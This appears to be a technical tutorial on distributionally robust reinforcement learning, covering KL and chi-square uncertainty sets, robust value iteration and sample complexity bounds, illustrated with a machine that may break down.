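KL divergence is well below half of chi-square divergence when a rare event becomes several times more likely, as breakdown does here. The worst-case model under chi-square, with a breakdown chance of 4.15%, has a KL divergence of 0.028. This is a little over half of a KL radius of 0.05, so the KL ball also contains models with a higher chance of breakdown.

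The third term of the expansion, which is δκ₃/(3 Var_p(V)) at the best λ, gives a good estimate of the difference. The machine's next value is nearly always V and occasionally 0, so its distribution has a long tail on the low side and κ₃ is negative. The term is −0.016V, equivalent to another 1.6 percentage points of breakdown probability. Adding this to 4.15% gives 5.8%, close to the exact 5.51%.

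An event with a nominal probability of 50% has no such tail, and the same two radii raise its probability to 65.8% under chi-square and 65.7% under KL. If the next-state values are normally distributed, every term beyond the variance vanishes from the KL expansion. Kuhn and colleagues credit Hu and Hong (2013) with showing that the KL worst case is then exactly the average minus √(2δ) standard deviations, at any radius. The chi-square worst case at the matching radius is higher because a normal distribution always has some values above the cap, but the difference is slight when the radius is small.

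### The worst case as a measure of risk

In finance, a risk measure summarises an uncertain loss in one number. Under a mild technical condition, every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions, so choosing a ball also means choosing an attitude to risk.

For the KL ball the corresponding measure is the entropic value-at-risk, which Ahmadi-Javid introduced. For a loss X and a tail probability a, it is

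min over λ > 0 of λ log E[exp(X/λ)] + λ log(1/a).

Substituting X = −V and a = exp(−δ) into the definition of entropic value-at-risk gives the KL dual with its sign reversed, so the worst-case expected value is minus the entropic value-at-risk of the loss −V. A radius of δ = 3 corresponds to a tail probability a of about 5%, and a radius of 0.05 to one of about 95%.

The more familiar conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst fraction a of outcomes, and it is never larger than the entropic version. Averaging over the worst fraction a means using a distribution q whose ratio q/p is at most 1/a. The logarithm of the ratio is then at most δ, so KL(q‖p) is at most δ too and q lies in the ball. Over the worst 95% of the machine's next states, the breakdown probability is 1.05%, compared with 5.51% in the KL worst case. The KL figure can be so much higher because a KL ball does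 not cap q/p at 1/a for rare events.

### Fixing the price instead of the radius

A common simplification is to choose λ in advance and drop the radius. The problem becomes

min over all q of E_q[V] + λ KL(q‖p) = −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)].

Kuhn and colleagues compare the KL worst case with risk-sensitive control, where a fictitious adversary may perturb a system's noise in any way but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence. This also allows every distribution over the nominal next states, with larger penalties for unlikely ones. For a small tilt, the result is approximately E_p[V] − Var_p(V)/(2λ), which penalises the variance, whereas a fixed radius penalises the standard deviation.

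Fixing λ avoids the search for it. Halving an interval twenty times narrows it about a million-fold, so a fixed radius takes roughly twenty passes through the next states, while a fixed λ takes one. The saving recurs at every state-action pair in every planning pass. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) gives the same reason for fixing λ in a statistical problem where one would otherwise have to solve for a new multiplier at every candidate threshold.

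With λ fixed, the designer can no longer say which environments the policy is prepared for. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from p gives an implied radius, but it depends on V. If λ = 3.812 and a working machine is worth 6.68, the implied radius is 0.05. If the designer measured reward in units ten times smaller, every value would be ten times larger, and the same λ would make breakdown almost certain, with an implied radius of 4.6. With units ten times larger, the breakdown probability would be 1.19% and the implied radius 0.0002. A fixed radius avoids this because the best λ then scales with V. A designer can easily correct for a change of units, but the same effect is harder to notice within one problem, where state-action pairs with widely spread next values get a large implied radius and the others a small one.

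The penalised score still guarantees that, for every distribution q, the expected next value is at least that score minus λ KL(q‖p). The guaranteed value therefore falls in proportion to the divergence, and the guarantee holds at any divergence. This may suit a designer who has no basis for choosing a radius. It is less suitable for a designer with measurements of the real system, because measurements can support a statement such as "the breakdown chance is at most 5%" but don't directly determine λ.

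### Worst cases and regularisation

In machine learning, regularisation means adding a penalty to the objective to keep the solution from fitting the training problem too closely. The expansions above have this form, since they subtract a term for the spread of V from the nominal average. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) work out the connection for whole decision processes in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. If only the rewards are uncertain, the robust value of a policy equals its ordinary value with a penalty that depends only on the policy. Familiar regularisers, such as the entropy term that encourages random actions, correspond to particular policy-dependent sets of reward functions. If the transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the value function.

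For transitions within a Euclidean distance β of the nominal ones in each state, the penalty is βγ‖V‖‖π‖, so no inner minimisation is needed. Here ‖V‖ is the Euclidean length of the value vector and ‖π‖ is that of the policy's action probabilities in the state. Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a five-by-five grid with both the penalty and an explicit worst-case calculation, and got the same values.

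KL and chi-square balls lead to a similar structure to the Euclidean ball but a different penalty. Adding a constant to V changes ‖V‖ but not the variance, so it leaves the KL and chi-square penalties unchanged. If every next state had value 8, a KL or chi-square ball would subtract nothing, while the Euclidean ball would still subtract something, because it contains vectors that do not sum to one and so are not probability distributions. The Euclidean theory also needs the radius to be small. One of its conditions amounts to requiring that β not exceed the smallest nominal transition probability out of the state, counting zeros, which keeps every entry in the ball from going negative. A chi-square ball needs no such condition, since the cap deals with negative probabilities at any radius, but it requires a search for α.

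## Planning with a known nominal model

With the worst case available at each state-action pair, planning changes in only one place. The robust Bellman operator T takes a table of values V and returns a new one:

The robust Bellman operator T is given by (TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over q in the ball at (s, a) of Σ q(s′) V(s′) ].

This section assumes that the planner knows the nominal model P₀ exactly, so there is no sampling error and any difficulty comes from optimizing against the worst-case model. The robust Bellman equation is V = TV, and its solution V* gives the best robust value from every starting state.

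### Robust value iteration

The algorithm takes the nominal model P₀, the rewards, γ, the radius and a target error ε, and starts from V = 0. In each pass, it solves the one-variable dual for every state and action, over λ for KL or α for chi-square, to get the worst-case expected value of the next state. It multiplies this value by γ and adds the reward to score the action, then sets each state's new value to its highest action score. It stops once no value changes by more than ε(1−γ) in a pass, and returns the highest-scoring action in each state.

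For the machine, a chi-square radius of 0.1 raises the breakdown chance at fast speed to 4.15%. Each pass replaces the value V of a working machine with the larger of 1 + 0.863V for fast and 0.8 + 0.9V for slow. The first pass gives 1 for fast and 0.8 for slow, the second gives 1.86 and 1.70, and fast running stays ahead for ten passes. After n passes, V is the best worst-case reward over n steps, and over ten steps or fewer the extra 0.2 per step is worth the risk. From the eleventh pass on, slow running has the larger value and the policy no longer changes, but V takes 62 passes to come within 0.01 of its limit of 8.

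### Convergence and the number of passes

The algorithm converges because T brings any two value tables closer together. Suppose V and W differ by at most d in every state, and let q* be the worst distribution in some ball for W. Then

min E_q[V] ≤ E_q*[V] ≤ E_q*[W] + d = min E_q[W] + d.

The same argument with V and W exchanged shows that the two worst cases differ by at most d. Adding the same reward and multiplying by γ leaves a gap of at most γd, and taking the best action cannot widen it. So T is a contraction with factor γ and has exactly one fixed point, V*. After n passes, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error.

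The stopping rule follows from the same inequality. The distance from V to V* is at most the change in the last pass plus γ times that distance, so it is at most the change divided by 1−γ. Grand-Clément gives the number of passes after which the rule must apply as about

(1/(1−γ)) log( c / (ε(1−γ)) ),

where c is the largest change in the first pass. For the machine with ε = 0.01, this comes to 70 passes, and with γ = 0.99 it would be 922. The radius does not appear in the formula, and neither does the number of states. Ordinary value iteration has the same convergence factor, as Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) show in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, so robustness does not add passes.

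An error of ε in the values can produce a larger loss in the policy. The general bound on that loss is 2γε/(1−γ), or 0.18 for the machine. Starting from V = 0 lowers the bound to ε. Rewards are never negative, so each pass can only raise V, and the policy that scores best against V has a robust value of at least V, which is within ε of the optimum.

### The cost of a pass

An ordinary pass averages over S next states for each of the SA state-action pairs, which takes about S²A operations. A robust pass repeats this for every trial value of λ or α, roughly twenty times for a precise search. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about 200 million operations instead of 10 million. Many problems need far fewer, because distributions in a KL or chi-square ball give no probability to next states that the nominal model rules out. If each action can lead to only ten states, the robust pass takes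 a hundredth as many operations.

The search doesn't have to be exact. Every λ and every α gives a lower bound on the worst case, so an imprecise search can only make the values too low. If each search falls short by at most η, the final values are too low by at most γη/(1−γ), which is 9η for the machine.

State-rectangular sets require more computation because each update is a game between the action probabilities and the transition model. *Robust Phi-Divergence MDPs* (2022) gives fast methods for these updates, with one pass taking about S²A operations for both KL and chi-square balls, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy. For chi-square, the best earlier method needed about S^4.5 A operations. For KL, the earlier method's running time per pass also grew with the square of the number of passes already made.

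### One model for good, or a new one at each step

In the robust objective, the adversary chooses one transition model and keeps it. The operator T takes a new minimum at every step, as if the adversary could choose again each time. The two give the same value when the uncertainty set is rectangular, and the proof also shows why the best policy needs neither memory nor randomisation.

Let π* be the greedy policy with respect to V*, and let P* be the model that uses the worst distribution for V* at every state-action pair. P* belongs to U because rectangularity lets the adversary choose the distribution at each pair independently.

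Suppose the designer uses π*. For every distribution q in the ball at the current state s, the immediate reward plus γE_q[V*] is at least V*(s). Applying this inequality at each step shows that the expected discounted return of π* is at least V*, even if the environment picks a new model at every step based on the full history.

Suppose the environment follows P* at every step. Then V* solves the ordinary Bellman equation for P*, so no policy can earn more than V*, even one that remembers the past or chooses at random. The deterministic policy π* is therefore optimal among all policies, and an adversary that can switch models gains nothing over one that commits to P*. Grand-Clément proves the same result for nonconvex (s,a)-rectangular sets.

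π* is therefore also an ordinary optimal policy for a single model, P*. Robust planning is still necessary because finding P* requires V*. P* is not the worst model for every policy, because the adversary would shift probability towards different states for a policy with different values.

When an uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states, P* may lie outside the set, and the argument fails. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and no decisions, where the system earns 1 whenever it stays in its current state. The set contains every model in which the next state is the first one with probability x, regardless of the current state. An adversary that can switch models at each step can always send the system to the other state, so the lowest return is zero. A fixed model must use the same x in both states, and with γ = 0.9 and a start in the first state,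 the lowest return under any fixed model is 4.99. If x could differ between the states, a single fixed model could always move the system to the other state, and both adversaries could force a return of zero.

Grand-Clément shows that if the adversary sees the current state and action before choosing, any linked set gives the same guarantee as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. The objection that rectangular sets combine changes no single cause could produce is therefore much weaker when conditions can shift between steps in response to what the system does. It is still justified for a machine with one unknown but constant friction coefficient.

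### A risk measure inside a risk measure

For a random next value X, write ρ(X) for its worst-case average over the KL ball, which is minus the entropic value-at-risk of the loss −X. If a policy collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, unrolling the robust Bellman equation gives

V = r₀ + γ ρ( r₁ + γ ρ( r₂ + … ) ).

Each ρ applies to the uncertainty that remains given the current state, so robust planning with a KL ball maximises a nested (iterated) entropic value-at-risk.

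Someone who cares about the total reward might instead apply the risk measure once, as ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). This is also a worst case over a KL ball, but the ball now contains distributions over entire histories. The divergence between two such distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so the adversary has one budget of δ for the whole run, whereas under the nested measure it has δ at every step.

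For the machine with δ = 0.05, the nested value of always running fast is 6.68. In the worst-case model behind this value, the machine works for 18 steps on average, and the adversary uses a divergence of 0.05 at each step, for an average total of 0.91. With a single budget of 0.05 over the whole run, the worst-case value of always running fast is 8.51. Always running slow is worth 8 under both measures, so a designer choosing between the two policies would run slow under the nested measure and fast under the single-budget measure.

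The single budget is harder to plan with. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, points out that the entropic value-at-risk of the total reward is not dynamically consistent. A plan that looks best at the start may not look best later, once part of the reward has been collected and the remaining risk has changed. The problem therefore does not readily reduce to a robust decision process. If it is written as one, the uncertainty set links transitions from different states and times, which rules out the step-by-step update.

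The nested measure has its own defect, because its value depends on when uncertainty resolves as well as on the distribution of the total. A job with two successive 1% chances of failure is as likely to fail as a job with a single 1.99% chance, but with δ = 0.05 the nested worst case is a 10.7% chance of failure for the first job and 7.8% for the second. Modeling the same process in finer time steps with the same radius therefore produces a more cautious policy.

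According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general conditions and with undiscounted rewards, only the entropic risk measure depends solely on the distribution of the total reward and permits step-by-step planning. This measure corresponds to the version that penalizes divergence with a fixed weight λ instead of limiting it to a radius. If the measure must also be coherent, only the average and the worst possible outcome remain.

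### How a small radius compounds

Over 50 steps at fast speed, the machine's chance of survival is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, under the nominal model and 0.9585⁵⁰, or about 12%, under the worst model within a chi-square radius of 0.1 at each step. If the designer instead put a single ball of radius 0.1 around the 50-step outcome, survival could fall only to 45%, and the radius would have to be almost 1 for it to fall to 12%.

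The effect on value depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the radius of 0.1 lowers the value of always running fast from 9.17 to 7.28, a loss of 21%. With γ = 0.99, the same radius lowers it from 50.3 to 19.6, a loss of 61%, because later rewards count for more and the machine is less likely to be working when they arrive. A radius that seems modest for one transition can therefore make the worst case very severe over a long horizon, so a radius chosen for one discount factor should be checked before it is used with another.

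### Policy iteration and policy gradients

Robust policy iteration computes the robust value of the current policy, switches each state to the action that is best given that value, and repeats until the policy stops changing. With σ = 0.1, the policy that always runs fast has a robust value of 7.28. One slow step followed by fast running is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 7.28 = 7.35, so the policy switches to slow, whose value is 8. One fast step followed by slow running is worth 7.90, less than 8, so the algorithm stops.

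The error after n rounds is at most γⁿ times the initial error, the same guarantee as for value iteration, and it holds for KL and chi-square balls because both are compact and convex. Each round takes more computation, however, because evaluating a policy requires solving a decision process in which the adversary chooses the transitions. Grand-Clément expects value iteration to take much less computation in general. Linear programming, a third standard method for ordinary planning, is hard to extend to robust planning because the robust operator takes a maximum of minima and so is neither convex nor concave in V. Grand-Clément gives an exact linear program for sets with flat faces, but it needs variables for each of the A^S deterministic policies, and KL and chi-square balls do not generally have flat faces.

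Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities in small steps that raise the value. Chi and colleagues attribute the popularity of these methods partly to how easily they combine with neural networks. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives another reason to consider them for robust problems, which is that value iteration converges quickly but each robust Bellman update can require too much computation in practice. If a policy has a unique worst model, the gradient of its robust value is the ordinary policy gradient under that model. Each step therefore still requires a robust evaluation, exact or approximate.

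The robust value is not a concave function of the policy, but gradient ascent has no suboptimal point at which to get stuck if the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state and the starting distribution gives every state some weight. If such a policy is not optimal, then in some state an action has a better worst-case score than the policy's current mixture, and moving a little probability to that action raises the robust value. This holds for both the KL and chi-square balls because they are rectangular. The result gives no rate of convergence, and gradient ascent with a fixed step size may not converge because the gradient can jump where the worst model changes. The result also does not extend to a neural network policy, which may be unable to change the action probabilities in one state without changing them in others.

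## Samples needed under chi-square uncertainty

When the nominal model is unknown, the plug-in method estimates it from simulator samples. For each state-action pair, the learner draws N next states, for NSA draws in total, and estimates each next state's probability as its share of the N draws. It then puts a chi-square ball of radius σ around each estimated distribution, runs robust value iteration, and returns the resulting policy.

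The radius stays at σ however large N is, because more samples reduce only the error in the ball's centre. Chen and colleagues show that the same guarantee holds for any planning algorithm that solves the estimated problem accurately enough, so robust policy iteration would also work.

With too few samples, the method can fail in a way that changing the radius σ cannot fix. In 100 trials at fast speed, the machine has a 37% chance of never breaking down. The estimated breakdown probability is then zero, and every distribution in the chi-square ball around that estimate also gives breakdown zero probability. The planner therefore values fast running at 10 and recommends it.

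### How the worst case magnifies sampling error

In ordinary planning, an error in the estimated probabilities causes a proportional error in the expected next value. In robust planning, the error also moves the ball, and the worst distribution moves with it. For a rare event like breakdown, the worst probability in a chi-square ball is

p + √(σ p(1 − p)),

and the square root is steep near zero. At p = 1% and σ = 1, a small error in p becomes an error 5.9 times as large in the worst-case probability. At p = 0.1%, the factor is 16.8. A total variation ball simply adds its radius to p, so the error passes through unchanged.

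After 1,000 trials at fast speed, the standard error of the estimated breakdown chance is about 0.3 percentage points, so estimates of 0.7% and 1.3% would both be unsurprising. For each estimate, the table gives the value a planner would compute for always running fast, with γ = 0.9. A total variation radius of 0.1 and a chi-square radius of 1 give almost the same value when the estimate is correct.

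| Estimated breakdown chance | Ordinary value | Robust value, total variation 0.1 | Robust value, chi-square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 9.41 | 5.09 | 5.51 |
| 1.0% (correct) | 9.17 | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| 1.3% | 8.95 | 4.96 | 4.68 |
| Difference between first and last row | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.83 |

Halving an error takes four times the data, so matching the accuracy of the ordinary value estimate would take about 3.4 times as many trials for the chi-square value and about an eleventh as many for the total variation value. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the geometry of the uncertainty sets. A total variation ball has nearly the same shape wherever its centre is, while the shape of a chi-square ball depends strongly on its centre, so misplacing the centre also distorts the ball.

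The chi-square worst case is an average minus √σ times a standard deviation, both computed on capped values, and sampling causes an error in each. The error in the average is about the standard deviation of the next value divided by √N. That standard deviation cannot be large at every step, because the total reward lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which limits its variance. Over the effective horizon, the errors in the average add up to about 1/√((1−γ)³N), so reaching error ε takes about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state-action pair, which is the benchmark for ordinary reinforcement learning.

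The error in the standard deviation has no such limit. Shi and colleagues bound it by roughly the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), divided by √N, and the error can be about this large even when the standard deviation is small. For the machine, the standard deviation is about √p V and its sampling error is about V/(2√N), which does not depend on p. Multiplying the bound by √σ and summing over 1/(1−γ) steps gives √σ/((1−γ)²√N). For this to fall below ε, N must be about σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

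### The current bounds

Shi and colleagues prove that the plug-in method finds a policy within ε of the best robust one, with high probability, from a total of about

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × (1 + max(√σ, σ)/(1−γ))

samples. They also prove a minimax lower bound, which is a number of samples below which every algorithm fails on at least one problem. It is

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) × (1 + σ/(1−γ)).

Both formulas omit constants, and the first also omits logarithmic factors. They hold for every radius and for any ε up to a constant fraction of 1/(1−γ). The next table gives their values for γ = 0.99, without the common factor SA/ε². Ordinary learning needs 10⁶ on the same scale.

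| Chi-square radius | Lower bound | Sufficient for the plug-in method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁶ |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |

The upper and lower bounds match when σ is below about (1−γ)² and when σ is about 1 or more. In the first range, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, and in the second it needs σ/(1−γ) times as much. Between these ranges, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by a factor of at most √(1/(1−γ)). For γ = 0.99, this limit is 10, but the ratio between the bounds peaks at 5.5, near σ = 0.01.

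The gap comes from one step in the proof of the upper bound. The sampling error depends on the variance of the next state's value under the nominal model, but the limit on total variance applies to the worst-case model, which the system follows in the robust problem. Shi and colleagues bound the difference between the two variances by √σ/(1−γ)², which introduces the √σ in the upper bound. The two bounds do not determine whether a sharper proof could remove this factor.

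In the abstract of the published paper, Shi and colleagues write that the sample requirement under chi-square uncertainty far exceeds the ordinary one. This holds for radii well above 1−γ. At smaller radii, the lower bound is within a constant factor of the ordinary requirement.

### Two models that are hard to tell apart

The lower bound is based on two versions of a small problem. The system starts in a state with no reward, where the learner chooses between two actions. Each action either moves the system to a goal state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or leaves it where it is. One action reaches the goal with probability q and the other with the slightly higher probability q + Δ. The versions differ only in which action is better.

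A tiny difference in these probabilities hardly matters for ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues make it matter for robust learning by setting q = σ/(1+σ), the largest q that a chi-square ball of radius σ can reduce to zero. The worse action then has no chance of reaching the goal in its worst case, while the better one still has a small chance.

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, two actions that succeed with probabilities 50% and 51% have values of 98.02 and 98.06 under the nominal model. In the worst case, their success probabilities fall to zero and about 1%, so their robust values are 0 and 50. An ordinary learner loses only 0.04 if it chooses the wrong action. A robust learner has to identify the better action, and it takes about 20,000 draws of each for the difference in success probabilities to equal two standard errors.

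The same calculation gives the general rate. Close to the threshold, raising the success probability by Δ raises its worst case by about (1+σ)Δ/2. When the worst-case success probability p is much smaller than 1−γ, the robust value is about p/(1−γ)². The robust values of the two actions therefore differ by ε when Δ is about 2(1−γ)²ε/(1+σ). Detecting a difference of Δ takes about q(1−q)/Δ² draws, and q(1−q) is σ/(1+σ)², so the number of draws needed is σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²), up to a constant. For σ below (1−γ)/4, Shi and colleagues set q to 1−γ instead and recover the ordinary rate.

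The last step extends the argument to every algorithm. Suppose some algorithm returned a policy within ε of the best with probability above 7/8 in both versions. We could then identify the version with the same probability from the action this policy prefers in the starting state. But with too few draws, any such test has an error probability of at least 1/8 in one of the versions, so the algorithm cannot exist.

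The factor SA comes from the theorem's assumption that the learner, like the plug-in method, receives the same number of draws for every state-action pair. In this problem, only the two actions in the starting state need careful sampling, so a learner free to concentrate its draws there could succeed with far fewer.

### Why total variation can need less data than ordinary learning

For a total variation ball, Chen and colleagues give a sample requirement of about

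SA / ((1−γ)² max(1−γ, σ) ε²),

where σ stands for the total variation radius, and a lower bound that matches it for radii not too close to 1. If the radius is below 1−γ, this is the ordinary requirement. Above that, the requirement falls as the radius grows. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.5, it is 2 × 10⁴ on the scale of the table, a fiftieth of the ordinary 10⁶.

The saving comes from what the adversary can do in a total variation ball. In any state, and whatever the nominal model allows, it can send the system to the worst state with an extra probability of σ. An advantage from starting in a good state therefore lasts only about 1/σ steps. If M is the highest robust value of a policy in any state and m is the lowest, then

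M ≤ 1 + γ((1 − σ)M + σm),

and rearranging shows that M − m is at most 1/(1 − γ + γσ). For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, robust values in different states differ by at most 2, whereas ordinary values can differ by 100. The variance of the next value shrinks accordingly, and so does the sampling error. Shi and colleagues show that the number of samples per pair is proportional to this range divided by (1−γ)²ε². A range of 1/(1−γ) gives the cube in the ordinary benchmark, and a range of 1/σ gives the lower rate.

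A chi-square ball does not have this effect because it cannot add next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. In the problem used to prove the lower bound, the goal state leads back to itself with certainty, so its robust value stays at 100, while the starting state's robust value may be 0.

In the worst case, learning a robust policy takes 5,000 times fewer samples under a total variation radius of 0.5 than under a chi-square radius of 1, even though the total variation ball is larger. It contains the whole chi-square ball because the total variation distance is at most half the square root of the chi-square divergence. The larger set lowers the reward that a robust policy can guarantee. For the machine with γ = 0.9, the best robust value is 8 under the chi-square radius of 1, achieved by running slow. Under the total variation radius of 0.5 it is 1.79, because the adversary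 can break the machine half the time at either speed.

### How the bounds improved

The first sample bounds for the plug-in method grew with the square of the number of states. Panaganti and Kalathil proved in 2022 that S²A(1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, this is about 2,000 times the current bound. Yang, Zhang and Zhang gave a similar bound in the same year, but with a factor that grows without limit as σ approaches zero. That factor can't be necessary, because a ball of radius zero gives the ordinary non-robust problem, which needs only finitely many samples.

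The extra factor of S comes from the proof. The planner computes its value table from the same samples as the estimated probabilities, so the errors in the two are related, while the usual formulas for sampling error assume they are not. Panaganti and Kalathil handled this with a bound that holds for all possible value tables at once. Because a table has S entries, covering all the possibilities adds a factor of S to the number of samples the proof requires. The same factor appears for the total variation set, and they wrote that they did not know whether it was fundamental there.

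In a 2023 preprint, Shi and colleagues removed the extra factor of S, the number of states, that appeared in earlier sample bounds. They adapted a leave-one-out argument from ordinary reinforcement learning. For each state s, they consider a modified problem in which s always leads back to itself and gives a fixed reward u. The value table of this problem does not depend on the samples drawn from s, so the usual concentration bounds apply. For one particular u, the modified problem has the same value table as the original. This u depends on the data, but because it is a single number, covering its possible values adds only a logarithmic factor to the bound.

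The preprint's upper bound for chi-square, SA(1+σ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²), was too large by a factor of 1/(1−γ) at small radii, and its lower bound was much further off. With γ = 0.99 and on the same scale as before, the lower bound rose to about 10⁷ at σ = 1/3, fell to 7 × 10⁴ at σ = 10 and to 99 at σ = 99, and then rose in proportion to σ. At σ = 99, it was 10⁸ times smaller than the upper bound of 10¹⁰ and 10⁴ times smaller than the ordinary requirement. This left open the possibility that a wide chi-square ball makes learning easier, as a wide total variation ball does. Yang, Zhang and Zhang's lower bound also left this open, because it fell steadily as the radius grew. The lower bound in the preprint's published version rises with the radius throughout, which rules out this possibility for the hardest problems.

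### What the bounds say about a particular problem

A minimax bound describes the best algorithm on the problem that is hardest for it, and it shows how the number of samples needed scales. At σ = 1, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies that number by 10,000, compared with 1,000 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The lower bound also shows that the plug-in method is close to the best possible for large radii, at least among methods that sample every state-action pair equally, so a designer gains little by looking for an algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee.

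The bounds are much less informative about how many samples a given application needs. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, running slow is worth 8 and running fast has a robust value of 5.04. The plug-in method selects running fast only if its estimate of the breakdown probability is below about 0.07%. With 500 trials, a single breakdown puts the estimate at 0.2%, so the method errs only if no breakdown occurs, which has a probability of 0.7%. The upper bound with ε = 1, however, gives 11,000 trials per pair, before constants and logarithms.

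The constants increase the required number of samples further. In the proof by Shi and colleagues, the bound on the policy's error has a leading constant of 550, which becomes about 300,000 when the bound is solved for N. For γ = 0.99, σ = 1 and ε = 1, the guarantee would require about 10¹⁶ draws per pair, even for a problem as small as the machine example. Researchers writing such proofs focus on getting the dependence on γ, σ and ε right and make little effort to keep the constants small.

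For a fixed problem, the number of samples needed also does not keep growing with the radius σ. Once σ exceeds 1/p_min − 1, increasing it further has no effect. Well above this threshold, the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, which takes on the order of 1/p_min draws per pair, up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound keeps rising because it uses a different hard problem for each σ, with a success probability closer to 1 when σ is larger.

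A designer can, however, check for the transitions that make the hard problem hard, where one next state has a high value and a nominal probability p close to σ/(1+σ), and the other possible next states all have much lower values. Near that point, a small error in p determines whether the worst-case model gives the valuable state any probability. The critical probability is about 9% for σ = 0.1 and 50% for σ = 1. An action whose value depends on such a transition needs many more samples than other actions.

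## Samples needed under KL uncertainty

If the machine never breaks down during the learner's trials, the estimated KL ball contains no model with breakdowns at any radius. The same is true under chi-square, but missing the breakdowns does more harm under KL, because a KL ball allows much larger increases in the probability of very rare events.

The table shows how far off a learner's value estimate is if it never sees a breakdown. With γ = 0.9, such a learner estimates the value of fast running as 10. The last two columns give the true robust value for a chi-square radius of 1 and a KL radius of 0.5.

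| Nominal breakdown chance | Worst case, chi-square | Worst case, KL | Value of fast, chi-square | Value of fast, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 22.2% | 5.04 | 3.34 |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 7.73 | 4.66 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 8.6% | 9.17 | 5.63 |
| 0.001% | 0.32% | 6.4% | 9.72 | 6.34 |

If the breakdown chance is 0.001% and the learner runs 10,000 trials, it has a 90% chance of seeing no breakdown. In that case, it overestimates the value of fast running by 0.28 under chi-square uncertainty and by 3.66 under KL. Since slow running is worth 8, the learner still makes the right choice under chi-square but makes the wrong one under KL.

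A KL learner therefore has to observe the rare events that matter, which takes at least 1/p draws for an event of probability p. This is why the sample bounds for KL contain p_min, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breakdown, the learner needs about 300 trials if the breakdown probability is 1% and about 300,000 if it is 0.001%.

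A designer cannot determine p_min from the data. After 1,000 trials without a breakdown, a breakdown chance of 0.3% is still plausible, and with a KL radius of 0.5 the robust value of fast running could be anything from 4.1 to 10. To use the bounds, the designer must assume a value or take it from knowledge of how the simulator works.

### Where the factor 1/p_min comes from

Let y be the worst-case probability of a bad event whose nominal probability is p. As long as the ball is too small to make the event certain, y satisfies KL(y‖p) = δ. Differentiating this equation, as Wang and colleagues do, shows how fast y moves when p moves:

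dy/dp = (y − p) / ( p(1 − p) log[ y(1 − p) / (p(1 − y)) ] ).

For a KL radius of 0.5, this slope is 6.4 at p = 1%, 25 at 0.1% and 126 at 0.01%. For a chi-square radius of 1, the slopes at the same values of p are 5.9, 17 and 51.

With N draws, the error in the estimate of p is about √(p/N). The chi-square slope grows as 1/√p, so p cancels and the error in y is about √σ/(2√N). The KL slope grows almost as fast as 1/p, so the error in y is about δ/√(pN), up to logarithmic factors. To keep this error constant as p shrinks, N must grow in proportion to 1/p.

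If the bad event ends all future reward, an error in y changes the value by up to 1/(1−γ) times as much. To know the value to within ε, the learner then needs about

δ² / (p (1−γ)² ε²)

draws. Wang and colleagues turn this calculation into a minimax lower bound. In their problem, the system makes one transition, either to a state that pays 1 per step forever or to a dead end that pays nothing. One action reaches the dead end with probability p_min and the other with a slightly higher probability, and the learner has to find out which is which.

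Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that, without a positive lower bound on the smallest probability, the error can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/β) for any β of 2 or more, depending on the problem. With β = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four.

### From exponential to polynomial bounds

The first finite-sample bounds for KL sets grew exponentially with the effective horizon. Panaganti and Kalathil's 2022 bound contains the factor exp(1/(1−γ)), up to a constant in the exponent, which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99. The factor comes from the dual formula, −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ. The error in a logarithm is roughly the error in its argument divided by the argument. Because values can reach 1/(1−γ), the average inside the logarithm can be as small as exp(−1/(λ(1−γ))), and the proofs divided by this minimum.

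Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, removed a factor of S, the number of states. They studied tasks that end after H steps. Because their algorithm works backwards from the last step and uses fresh samples for each step, the value table for the next step doesn't depend on the current step's samples, and the proof doesn't have to cover every possible value table. They gave two bounds for KL. One still grows exponentially with H. The other replaces the exponential with 1/p_min², which they noted could be even larger, since p_min can be arbitrarily small. They left open whether a bound could avoid both.

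The dead-end problem shows that any bound must either depend on p_min or grow exponentially with the effective horizon. Suppose a safe action always reaches the rewarding state and a risky one reaches the dead end with probability p. The worst-case probability of the dead end is at least δ/log(1/p), so choosing the risky action loses about δ/((1−γ) log(1/p)). If p is exp(−δ/(2(1−γ)ε)), the loss is about 2ε, but the learner needs on the order of 1/p draws to see a single dead end. With γ = 0.99, δ = 1 and ε = 1, this is about 5 × 10²¹ draws.

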